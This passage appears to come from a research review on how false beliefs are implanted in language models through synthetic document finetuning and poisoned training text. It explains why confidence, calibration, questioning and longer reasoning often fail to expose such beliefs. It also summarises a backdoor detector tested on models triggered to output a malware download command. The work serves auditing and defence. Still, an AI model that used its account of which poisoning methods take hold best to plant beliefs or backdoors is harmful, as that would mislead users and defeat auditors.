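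Whether a falsehood replaces a true belief depends on how plausible the falsehood is, and even a familiar fact can have a very plausible false replacement. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which looks like the reverse of Slocum and colleagues' result. But one of the facts that shifted most often was that hockey is played with a puck, and its false replacement was "ball". That replacement was easy to make plausible because some of the training texts described street hockey, where players do use a ball.

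Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models held them as strongly as the smaller ones or more so. They suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of finetuning data, and do so equally well when the data is false.

### Repetition, variety and the apparent source

Implanted claims usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models stated most of the subtle claims and earlier events when asked, and they kept adopting egregious claims more strongly with more text. Churina and colleagues needed far less text per claim, but they used much smaller models and looked mainly at short factual answers, whereas SDF is meant to implant beliefs that the model also applies elsewhere.

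Repeating documents can substitute for writing new ones, up to a point. Slocum and colleagues kept the length of training fixed but used fewer different documents, so the model trained on each one more often. It believed the more plausible claims just as strongly, but its belief in one egregious claim dropped from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000.

The variety of the training documents affects how well a model can use a claim. In another experiment, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of different prompts used to write them. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as models trained on more varied documents when asked directly for the suspect fact, but much worse on tasks that required using the claim indirectly. If this holds for natural text, one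 press release copied across thousands of websites would teach a model to repeat a claim, while a misconception that appears in recipes, forum threads and textbooks would also affect its reasoning.

Documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another on the details. Realism mattered much less. The original Llama model rated many of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its answers.

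The apparent reliability of the source had little effect on belief. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that models learn during training to give more weight to documents that look trustworthy. To test this, Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents so that one version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to invented ones, and a third removed all names and credentials. Belief was about the same in each. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

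A claim's source does matter when a model's prompt contains conflicting claims. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models and found that they favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. Repetition is therefore powerful in both settings, while a source's credibility seems to help mainly when the model can compare the competing texts side by side.

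### Claims that the training text labels false

Language models can learn false claims even from documents that carry an explicit warning. Slocum and colleagues placed a notice above every synthetic document saying that it was made up to give language models a false belief. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, but this ability did not stop them from learning the claims.

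Mayne, McKinney and colleagues followed up on this result in *Negation Neglect* (2026), using claims that hardly anyone would believe, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics or that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. They surrounded each document with several sentences warning that the story was fabricated, and finetuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on these documents. They then asked the model 50 questions about each of six claims.

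Before training, the model's answers supported the claims 2.5% of the time. This rose to 88.6% after finetuning on documents with warnings, and to 92.4% after finetuning on the same documents without them. Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Yet when the researchers put the documents with warnings in the original model's prompt, its answers supported the claims only 15.3% of the time. The model could interpret the warnings in its prompt, but finetuning on them did not have the same effect.

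The wording of the denial turned out to be crucial:

- Warnings that also gave the true version, such as the name of the real winner, reduced belief to 39.9%.
- Documents that put the denial in the claim's own sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced it to 0% for one of two claims tested and 7% for the other.
- Labels that called the story fiction, or gave it a 3% chance of being true, failed almost completely. In a smaller model, belief rose from 12% to above 97%.

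The 7% came from documents denying that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was a dentist. The model also denied it when asked an open question, but it tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. It had learned to associate Holloway with the word "dentist" without coming to believe he was one.

The training procedure may partly explain this. A document with a warning at the top still contains many sentences saying that Sheeran won, and finetuning trains the model to predict those sentences word by word. When the denial is inside the sentence, finetuning trains the model to predict a true statement instead.

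Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to predict such documents and still reject the claim in them. They used documents claiming that Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and added 150 practice answers that denied it. With these answers in the training data, the model predicted the documents equally well and kept denying the eruption. When the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents, belief in the eruption quickly returned. A model can therefore learn to predict the documents without believing the claim, but ordinary finetuning moves it away from that solution, and the researchers don't know why.

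One kind of label did work. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose opening instructions set out the false universe context, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. The model no longer held the belief once the instructions were removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its normal answers. A simpler possibility is that the model could copy the claim from the instructions, so training did little to store it in the weights. A small side experiment by Mayne and colleagues fits this explanation. They put a description of the claim in the user's message and trained the model only on the document that followed. The model did not take up the belief, even without any instruction to pretend.

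How far these failures extend to pre-training is uncertain. Models identify Hogwarts as fictional, although many texts describe it as a real place. But the web also contains many documents that discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films, while finetuning on one fabricated story provides no comparable documents.

Retracted papers are probably the closest natural case, since a retraction notice often sits above text that still presents the finding as sound. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found some models that repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. The researchers could not tell whether the models had learned the conclusions despite the notices or from copies without one.

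## Why does the model's confidence not give the falsehood away?

An investigator who doubts an answer can check how confident the model is in it. This often exposes a guess, because a model that hasn't learned the answer tends to divide its probability among many possibilities. The check works badly for a corrupted belief, because the training that instilled the falsehood also made the model confident in it.

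### Calibrated to the text, wrong about the world

During training, the loss is the penalty that the algorithm tries to reduce. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose that 95% of the passages that answer a question give the false answer and 5% give the true one. If a model gives the false answer probability p and the true answer 1 − p, its average loss on those passages is

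L(p) = −0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.95/p + 0.05/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.95. The loss there is about 0.20. A model that hedged with p = 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave the truth a probability of 0.95 would have a loss of 2.85, about 14 times the minimum. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the false answer with 95% confidence, which is the probability that a passage drawn at random from the corpus gives that answer.

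Kalai and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. They take all the statements to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare their total probability with their share of the training text. The gap between the two, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. If we multiply the probabilities of these statements by a factor s, and then rescale all the model's probabilities so that they still sum to one, the loss changes at a rate equal in size to δ as s moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment would therefore lower the loss, and a training algorithm that can find such adjustments will keep making them until the gap nearly disappears.

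Nothing in that step depends on whether the text is true. Kalai and colleagues' proof that models err even after training on error-free text does depend on it. Their main result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities would fail to separate valid statements from errors in an equal mixture of the two. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny for birthdays. When δ is also small, a model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones must give many wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues discuss false training text only in an informal paragraph headed "garbage in, garbage out", where they expect base models to repeat it.

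The two sources of error have opposite effects on confidence. If the corpus never mentions someone's birthday, the best a model can do is spread its probability over the whole year, at about 0.3% per date. Its answer will almost certainly be wrong, and the low probability is a warning. If the corpus mostly gives one false date, the model assigns most of its probability to that date, so there is no low probability to warn of the error.

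Whether the second model is miscalibrated depends on the reference it is measured against, and Liu and colleagues want researchers to state that reference. If the reference is a poisoned corpus, 450°F is the correct oven temperature. Kalai and colleagues note that some researchers define hallucination as output with no basis in the training data. A corrupted belief is not a hallucination by that definition.

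Real training only approximates the 95% figure. With nine false texts for every true one, an exact match would give a log-likelihood difference of about −2.2, but Churina and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model averaged −4.5. It was more confident in the falsehoods than the texts justified, perhaps because it trained on the same 52 facts so many times. A falsehood that appears in 60% of passages should get a probability near 0.6, and low confidence would then be a useful clue. But in Churina and colleagues' experiments, the share of ambiguous answers stayed about level as the proportion of false texts rose, so mixed evidence does not necessarily make a model's answers more ambiguous.

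Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. They also note that training after pre-training reduces some errors learned from the corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers are unlikely to train against a falsehood they have never heard of.

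### How an average hides ten false beliefs

A model can pass a calibration test while still holding corrupted beliefs. For example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.95. Ten come from corrupted beliefs and are wrong. If 96% of the other 990 are right, overall accuracy is 95.04% and the expected calibration error is 0.0004, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated.

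The 990 sound answers here are right slightly more than 95% of the time, which hides the ten bad ones. But even if the 990 were right exactly 95% of the time, overall accuracy would be 94.05%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would still be less than one percentage point.

A stricter confidence cutoff would not help either. All 1,000 answers have the same confidence, so any cutoff keeps or discards all of them. Checking the answers against an outside source would work, but slowly. An auditor who checked 100 at random would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten, and would find about four ordinary errors.

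### What uncertainty measures detect

Researchers have several ways to estimate a model's confidence in a single answer. The simplest is token probability, often just the probability of the answer's first token. A variant subtracts the probability of the second most likely option to measure how strongly the model favors its top choice.

An investigator can get a model's stated confidence by asking for a percentage along with the answer or in a follow-up question. In another method, P(True), the investigator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability the model assigns to the reply "true".

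Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how many answers agree. A simple count would treat "450°F" and "450 degrees Fahrenheit" as disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that have the same meaning and then measuring how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

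Here p(c) is the probability of group c. The result is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread across more meanings. Some studies use an approximation that averages the logarithms over the groups.

The table shows four invented cases. In one, the model's guess is spread evenly over ten dates, and in the other three the model considers only two oven temperatures.

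| Case | Probability of top answer | Lead over runner-up | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at a birthday | 0.10 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Undecided between 350°F and 450°F | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Settled on 350°F (true) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Settled on 450°F (false) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The measures pick out the guess and the undecided model, but they give the same values for the settled truth and the settled falsehood. They depend only on how the model divides its probability among answers, and the two settled models divide it identically. Repeated sampling has the same limitation, since both models would give their preferred answer about 19 times in 20. It also repeats a single question, so it cannot show whether the answers to logically related questions are consistent.

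A model's stated confidence comes from the same weights as its answer, so it is a weaker check than it seems, even though the model could in principle reconsider when asked. A model trained on thousands of recipes with 450°F and few with 350°F has little stored information that would count against answering 450°F.

Kalai and colleagues propose a reform to discourage guessing, but it has the same difficulty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best if it always guesses. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions, giving one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points, so answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. A model that gives each of ten dates a 10% chance should now say "I don't know".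 A model with 95% confidence in 450°F should still answer, since its expected score by its own probabilities is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or half a point, but it loses nine points because 450°F is wrong.

### How common are confident errors?

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give wrong answers with unusually high confidence. They call these answers "delusions", a term borrowed from psychiatry. A wrong answer counts as a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in its correct answers on the same set of questions.

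They tested open models on two sets of factual questions. The table gives results for one set, TriviaQA. All the measures in a column score the same answers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered wrongly | 28.8% | 17.4% | 39.8% | 24.7% |
| Delusions among wrong answers, by token probability | 25.5% | 32.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| By agreement between samples | 20.1% | 53.2% | 32.1% | 41.9% |
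| By P(True) | 35.3% | 77.8% | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| By stated confidence | 62.0% | 38.8% | 77.8% | 29.8% |

The larger models made fewer errors, but by three of the four measures a larger share of their errors were delusions. Better models' errors may therefore be rarer but harder to spot. The share varies widely with the measure, though. For the small Llama model it is 20% by one measure and 62% by another, so no single figure describes how common delusions are. Combining token probability, sampling and P(True) lowered the share in most cases, but delusions still made up 17% to 44% of errors across five models.

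Delusions were also harder to correct than other errors. When the researchers told models to decline questions they could not answer, the models declined less often on questions where they had delusions than on questions where they made other errors. This difference remained after finetuning on examples that replaced wrong answers with "I don't know". When asked to reconsider, models kept their delusions more often than their other wrong answers.

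None of this shows where the errors came from, since nobody knows exactly what was in these models' pre-training data. Xu and colleagues therefore experimented with ALCUNA, a set of questions about invented entities, so that a model's earlier knowledge would not interfere. As they raised the share of wrong answers in the training data, accuracy fell and the share of delusions rose.

Delusions also increased faster when most of the wrong answers to a question were the same than when they were scattered. In some conditions with scattered answers, delusions became rarer as the researchers added more bad data. The loss calculation predicts this, because the model splits probability among different wrong answers but concentrates it on a repeated one. The most worrying kinds of false text are therefore the hardest to detect through confidence. An attacker will normally plant one chosen falsehood,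 and a misconception becomes popular because many people repeat the same version.

A confident error still doesn't prove that the training text was false. Some of the models made confident errors, or delusions, even with no wrong answers in the data. For each of these delusions, the training set contained an average of 27 similar questions whose correct answer was the one the model wrongly gave. The model had apparently carried the answer over from a similar question. Removing the most similar questions and retraining cut the error rate from 6.8% to 3.8%, and the share of errors that were delusions from 9.9% to 3.8%.

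Evidence from outside the model worked better than confidence. With 20 relevant passages for each question, the small Llama model's delusions fell from 7.3% of all answers to 2.6%. Its other errors fell by about the same proportion, so confidence in the wrong answer did not make the passages less useful. A vote by other models reduced delusions less than other errors. Under the loosest voting rule, delusions fell by 41% and other errors by 65%, while correct answers also dropped from 69% to 59% of the total. Models trained on overlapping web text may share some of their confident errors, which would explain the difference.

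### Confident errors on facts the model knows

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025) and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (*HACK*, 2025) found that models can also be confident when they slip.

Both studies collected errors much as Simhi, Herzig and colleagues had, starting from questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. The new prompts included a child asking for help with a school project and an ordinary request to a knowledgeable assistant. The researchers then measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer using token probability, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

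The cutoff for "certain" is the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones, counting each certain error and each uncertain correct answer as one mistake. The researchers set it using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made it stricter than the natural mixture would have and so reduced the number of errors that counted as certain.

*HACK* found that models were highly certain in between 9% and 43% of their slips, or wrong answers to questions they knew, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the share measured by token probability was about 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Measured by semantic entropy, it was 11% and 20%. Models slipped on only about 4% to 14% of the questions they knew, so high-certainty slips were a small part of all answers.

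The high-confidence slips were not random noise, however. On Natural Questions, the sets of these slips that Mistral-7B made under different groups of prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of slips of the same size. Finetuning for chat made the model's confidence less informative. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's slips had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's slips had a probability of at least 0.9.

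The 9–43% is not an estimate of how many corrupted beliefs a model holds confidently. A model that has learned 450°F gets the oven question wrong on all six attempts, so the researchers would have discarded that question at the start. Simhi and colleagues say they leave errors in which the model is certain of a wrong answer it takes to be true for future work. *HACK* includes a category for errors a model makes with certainty when it lacks the knowledge, and suggests that they may come from memorised false information or confident invention, but its certainty percentages cover only errors on known facts.

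The slips do show that a model can be highly confident in an error even when it has a better answer. An investigator therefore has little reason to expect the model's confidence to fall when the model has no better answer.

### What current guessing rates leave out

These studies used small or mid-sized open models from 2023 and 2024. For current commercial models, the nearest public measurements come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, drawn from authoritative sources. It scores both what a model recalls and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly.

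In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm behind the benchmark, reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's models guess far less. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

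The rate does not distinguish guesses from corrupted beliefs, because it counts both as wrong answers where the model should have answered correctly or declined. A low rate also does not mean that a model has few corrupted beliefs. Suppose two models each fail to answer 1,000 questions correctly, and each gives wrong answers to ten of them because of corrupted beliefs. At a rate of 59%, the first model gives 590 wrong answers, and the ten are under 2% of them. At a rate of 4%, the second gives 40 wrong answers, and the ten are a quarter of them. The second model is much safer to use overall, but a user who trusts it because it usually admits ignorance may be less prepared for the falsehoods that remain.

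### Could too much confidence be a warning?

A model repeatedly trained on a falsehood might state it with abnormally high confidence, which could itself reveal the falsehood. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor detector on this idea. They observed that a backdoored model produces the attacker's text with almost complete certainty from one token to the next, a pattern they call "sequence lock". Ordinary writing also contains very predictable tokens, but it eventually reaches a point where several continuations are reasonable, and the probability of the most likely token drops.

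ConfGuard detects the missing drop in probability by counting consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. It resets the count whenever a token falls below that level and raises an alarm when the count reaches ten. It needs no second model or clean data, and it added only 0.02 seconds to a response that took 5.42 seconds without it.

The researchers tested ConfGuard on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five kinds of trigger, including rare words and Shakespearean style. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model output a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. On the Llama model, ConfGuard caught between 97.0% and 99.4% of the backdoored responses, on average, in each of three datasets. It wrongly flagged 1.7% to 7.8% of the clean ones. A detector based on perplexity caught 89% on one of those datasets but also flagged 53% of clean responses.

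These are strong results for fixed malicious text, but Wang and colleagues did not test the method on false factual claims, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would find them.

One difference is repetition. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data, and all of them had the same target text. With 10,000 examples and three passes through the data, the model would train on that text 3,000 times and on each clean example three times, and this contrast produces the lock. Outside that setup, true claims may also appear thousands of times, so a model can be as confident that water freezes at 32°F as it is in a false claim about ovens.

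ConfGuard's false alarms support the same conclusion. The rate was highest, averaging 18.6%, for the Qwen model on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained on those questions or similar ones. If so, the detector was responding to well-learned text, which includes much of what a model correctly knows.

A backdoor's target is also a fixed string long enough to fill the ten-token window, whereas "450°F" takes only a few tokens and the sentence around it can vary. Documents that teach the claim in many wordings, as in synthetic document finetuning (SDF), give the model many ways to phrase it, so token probabilities should drop between phrases even if the number itself always has a high probability. Most corrupted beliefs also have no trigger, so there are no normal responses to the same kind of question to compare with the suspicious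 ones.

An investigator could drop the ten-token rule and flag any short answer with very high confidence, but most of the flagged answers would be true. Xu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. The small Llama model answered 69.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and another 7.3% of its answers were delusions, as measured by token probability. If half of the correct answers were above the average confidence for correct answers, about five out of six answers above that line would be right. The rest would include errors of every origin, and only some would be corrupted beliefs.

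The method might still catch a falsehood that reached the corpus as one press release copied word for word across thousands of websites, because a model could then reproduce whole sentences with near certainty. But a model could also reproduce a software licence or a famous speech with near certainty, so someone would have to check the claims in the flagged passages to find the false ones.

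## Can questioning the model expose the belief?

Every confidence measure examines the answer to a single question. An investigator can also ask several related questions and check whether the answers contradict each other, which requires no outside reference. If a model says that cakes bake at 450°F, and also that a sponge cake burns within half an hour at that temperature, something is wrong with its account of baking.

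In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed tests of this kind for tasks where nobody knows the right answer. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then get worse, although records cannot get worse. A model acting as a judge granted bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's history.

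### What to ask

The simplest consistency check is to reword the question. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank phrasings of 38 types of fact, to do this (*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, 2021). Every model they tested was poor at giving the same answer across phrasings, though consistency was much worse for some types of fact than others. Rewording can expose a shallow association. For example, the model that denied Brennan Holloway was a dentist, yet wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank, would fail this check.

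Negation allows a numerical test. A claim A and its denial cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so a consistent model's probabilities satisfy

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Suppose a model gives "cakes usually bake at 450°F" a probability of 0.95 and "cakes do not usually bake at 450°F" a probability of 0.60. These should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.55, so at least one is wrong. This test only works with an exact negation. The probabilities of "cakes usually bake at 450°F" and "cakes usually bake at 350°F" can sum to less than 1 if the model also considers other temperatures.

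Several other checks come from research on knowledge editing, in which researchers deliberately change a fact in a model and then ask what else should change. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests whether an edit spreads to the facts that depend on it and leaves other related facts alone. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it to models that generate text by filling in blanks. Even among successfully edited facts, the score for logical implications was only 0.33 for one model and 0.50 for another, though these scores are based on just nine and eight facts, respectively.

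*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses rules to generate the dependent facts. One rule says that if a country's president changes, its first lady becomes the new president's spouse. Other rules reverse a relation, so a question about a country's capital becomes one about which country has a given city as its capital. A multi-step question chains several facts, each supplying the subject of the next. As *Reason-KE++* (2025) points out, changing any of these facts can change the final answer, but a model can also reach an answer by a shortcut that skips them.

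The table applies these checks to two imaginary models. Both output 450°F when asked directly, but one has learned little more than the number, while the other has learned a full false account of baking.

| Check | Question | Learned only the number | Learned a full false account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | What should I set the oven to for a sponge? | 350°F | 450°F |
| Negation | True or false: cakes do not usually bake at 450°F | True | False |
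| Reversed relation | What do people usually bake at 450°F? | Pizza and crusty bread | Cakes, pizza and crusty bread |
| Implication | What happens to a sponge after 35 minutes at 450°F? | It burns | It rises evenly under a dark crust |
| Multi-step | What is the usual cake temperature in Celsius? | About 180°C | About 230°C |
| Other language | The direct question, in French | 180°C | 230°C |

### Why a coherent falsehood passes

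The model that learned only the number contradicts itself on every row, while the other model never does. Answers are consistent if they could all be true together, and it is possible to invent any number of details that fit with cakes baking at 450°F. One training conversation that Slocum and colleagues generated for the cake claim says that 450°F gives a perfect dark crust and an even rise within 45 minutes. A model trained on such text can answer a question about burnt sponges without contradicting the claim.

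The sum rule has the same weakness. A model that assigns 0.95 to a false claim and 0.05 to its denial satisfies the rule exactly, as does a model that assigns 0.05 to the claim and 0.95 to the denial.

To expose a coherent false account, an investigator has to ask about something it doesn't cover, such as what happens to sugar at high heat or what temperature a cake tin's instructions recommend. Some falsehoods can be tested with far more of these questions than others. An inverse cube law of gravity would affect orbits, tides and the length of the year, but hardly anything else depends on whether Dustin Johnson turned down a golf tour in 2022. A contradiction shows only that at least one answer is false, so the investigator still has to find out which.

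Contradictions can also arise for reasons unrelated to the belief being tested. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models' probability judgements break the sum rule, so a sum of 1.1 means little unless sums for well-known facts come much closer to 1. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, a poisoned model called a hockey puck a "ball" in both direct and true/false questions. When asked for a yes or no, or for an answer in a fixed data format, it often produced malformed text. A checker could mistake those responses for signs that the model still knew the truth, but they occurred because the training had damaged its ability to follow instructions.

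Disagreement between a model's answers in different languages is similarly hard to interpret. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) further trained an English model on Persian text. Facts about Persian-related subjects that were rare in the English data carried over to Persian at close to the rate expected by chance, and even facts about very common subjects carried over only moderately well. A model may therefore answer differently in Persian because it never connected the fact to that language.

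A more ambitious approach measures how well a belief fits with everything else the model accepts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that equally supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The Oslo belief is more fragile, although its own probability doesn't show it. They define the stability of a belief P as

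γ(P) = share of statements x for which P(P given x) stays above the belief threshold

where x ranges over all the other statements in the test that the model does not reject. If a belief stays above the threshold beside 80 of 100 such statements, its stability is 0.8. Dies and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the model's activations.

Across 12 models and three subjects, a belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in stability. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more when repeatedly challenged in 83.3% of model-subject combinations. This suggests that related claims provide information that confidence does not. But Dies and colleagues did not test implanted falsehoods, and a falsehood with its own supporting details could score as very stable.

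### Twenty-four implanted claims under questioning

Slocum and colleagues' experiments come closest to showing what questioning can do when the falsehood is known. They implanted each of their 24 claims separately, by three methods:

- **Prompting:** Claude wrote 20 prompts designed to convince the model of the claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. The weights did not change.
- **Direct weight editing:** A method called AlphaEdit rewrote stored associations, for example by linking the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers broke each false account into single-sentence edits.
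- **Synthetic document finetuning (SDF):** The model trained on documents that assumed the claim, as described earlier.

They then ran the tests of generality and robustness on each model. The generality tests were practical tasks (such as the smart-oven program), questions about the claim's implications, and rough calculations known as Fermi estimates. Some estimates were only distantly related to the claim. For example, a model with the false law of gravity might have to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

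The researchers applied pressure with the warning about false training and the four-turn debate, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the opponent. They also gave the model a passage containing the claim and asked what was wrong with it. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true fact, and they left out ambiguous answers.

| Test | Prompting | Direct weight editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
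| Practical tasks | Usually used the claim, unless egregious | Often failed to use it | Usually used the claim, unless egregious |
| Implications and Fermi estimates | Usually reasoned from it | Mostly failed to | Usually reasoned from it |
| Warning about false training | Belief fell substantially | Weak belief | Belief fell slightly |
| Critique of a false passage | Belief fell substantially | Weak belief | Usually missed the error, except in the least plausible claims |
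| Four-turn debate | Often gave the claim up | Weak belief | Usually kept the claim and argued back |

Direct weight editing often installed one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest, so the result resembled the imaginary model that learned only the number. Making more edits per claim did not reliably help. AlphaEdit links the model's internal representation of a short subject to a new object, which suits "the capital of France is Rome" but not a story with causes and consequences. Consistency checks should therefore work fairly well against edits like these, but they are much less promising against false training text, which is how corrupted beliefs normally arise.

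Prompting is a useful comparison because it leaves the original knowledge in the weights. The prompted models passed many of the tests of use, but pressure then exposed them. Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions and multiple choice, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Pressure can therefore often distinguish a pretence from a corrupted belief when direct questions can't.

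Pressuring the models did not reliably separate SDF beliefs from true ones. In debates, the SDF models often tried to convince Claude that it was wrong by citing details from the false account. Those details can still help an investigator, who can look up a named researcher or a dated study.

Explaining SDF to the models did not weaken their belief in the implanted claims either. Before implanting the claims, Slocum and colleagues trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a public article explaining SDF. They gave another set the article in the prompt. One likely reason neither approach helped is that a model can know about the technique without knowing which of its beliefs came from it.

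### Why egregious claims were the exception

The most natural explanation for why egregious claims take a weaker hold is that SDF adds a belief without removing the large body of knowledge around it. The false law of gravity conflicts with everything the model learned about orbits from textbooks, problem sets and encyclopedias, and 40,000 documents can't replace all of that. A request to find the error in a passage makes that knowledge relevant. This would explain why the gravity model used the inverse cube law in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text.

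Questioning most easily exposes the falsehoods that any educated reader would notice anyway. It is less effective at exposing subtle technical errors and invented recent events, which are also much harder for a reader to spot.

Sutradhar and Roger found that the wording of a challenge can be less obvious. They implanted 25 false claims in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a separate SDF model for each. One claim in their worked examples says that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Their questions approach it from several directions:

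- A practical task asks for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that takes account of climate and altitude.
- An implication question asks which national capital in North America is the highest. The true answer is Mexico City.
- An estimate asks how many metres above sea level Canada's capital sits.
- A question with a true premise mentions that New York is on the Atlantic coast and asks about ferry routes for seeing the skyline.

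The ferry question tests the belief indirectly. To stay consistent with the false claim, a model has to contradict the user. If it recommends ferries instead, it has dropped the claim even though no one argued against it. In a separate test, a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. Sutradhar and Roger counted the belief as held only if the model asserted it at the start and after both objections. On both tests, SDF models maintained the claim better than models given it in a prompt.

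Translating open-ended questions did not expose the false beliefs of Slocum and colleagues' models. They gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the synthetic documents were in English. Churina and colleagues had found weaker transfer into Russian, but their models were at least ten times smaller and learned from short, narrow texts, so the difference may reflect model size or the variety of the documents. Asking in another language takes little effort, but getting the same answer is poor evidence that a claim is true.

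### Does it help to make the model think longer?

Longer reasoning, which might give a model time to detect a contradiction, barely weakened the six claims implanted in Qwen3-32B. Slocum and colleagues lengthened the reasoning in four ways. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, and told the model to think for between five seconds and a full working day. They also forced the reasoning to exact lengths by cutting it off when it ran over and blocking the token that would have ended it early.

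The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model mostly repeated itself. Longer reasoning also had little effect when they showed the model the complete true and false accounts and asked which was more likely.

The reasoning transcripts suggest why. A model usually adopted either the true or the false version early and switched to the other in at most 10% of cases. Its later reasoning came from the same weights and built on the version it had first adopted. When Churina and colleagues asked their poisoned models to reason step by step, the models also retrieved the false answer first and then produced steps that supported it.

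Longer reasoning left belief about as strong in every class of claim, including egregious ones. Models rarely switched sides, and the classes differed only in the direction of those switches. Models usually switched from the falsehood to the truth on egregious claims, but from the truth to the falsehood on more plausible ones, so longer reasoning can lead a model away from a correct first answer.

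These results may not hold for future models. Slocum and colleagues suspect that reasoning training rewards models for solving problems but gives them little practice at questioning their own beliefs. Developers could train that skill directly. Greater capability alone has not been enough so far. The false claims took hold especially well in the GPT-4.1 family, the most capable family they tested, and best in its largest model.

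### Questioning by a second model

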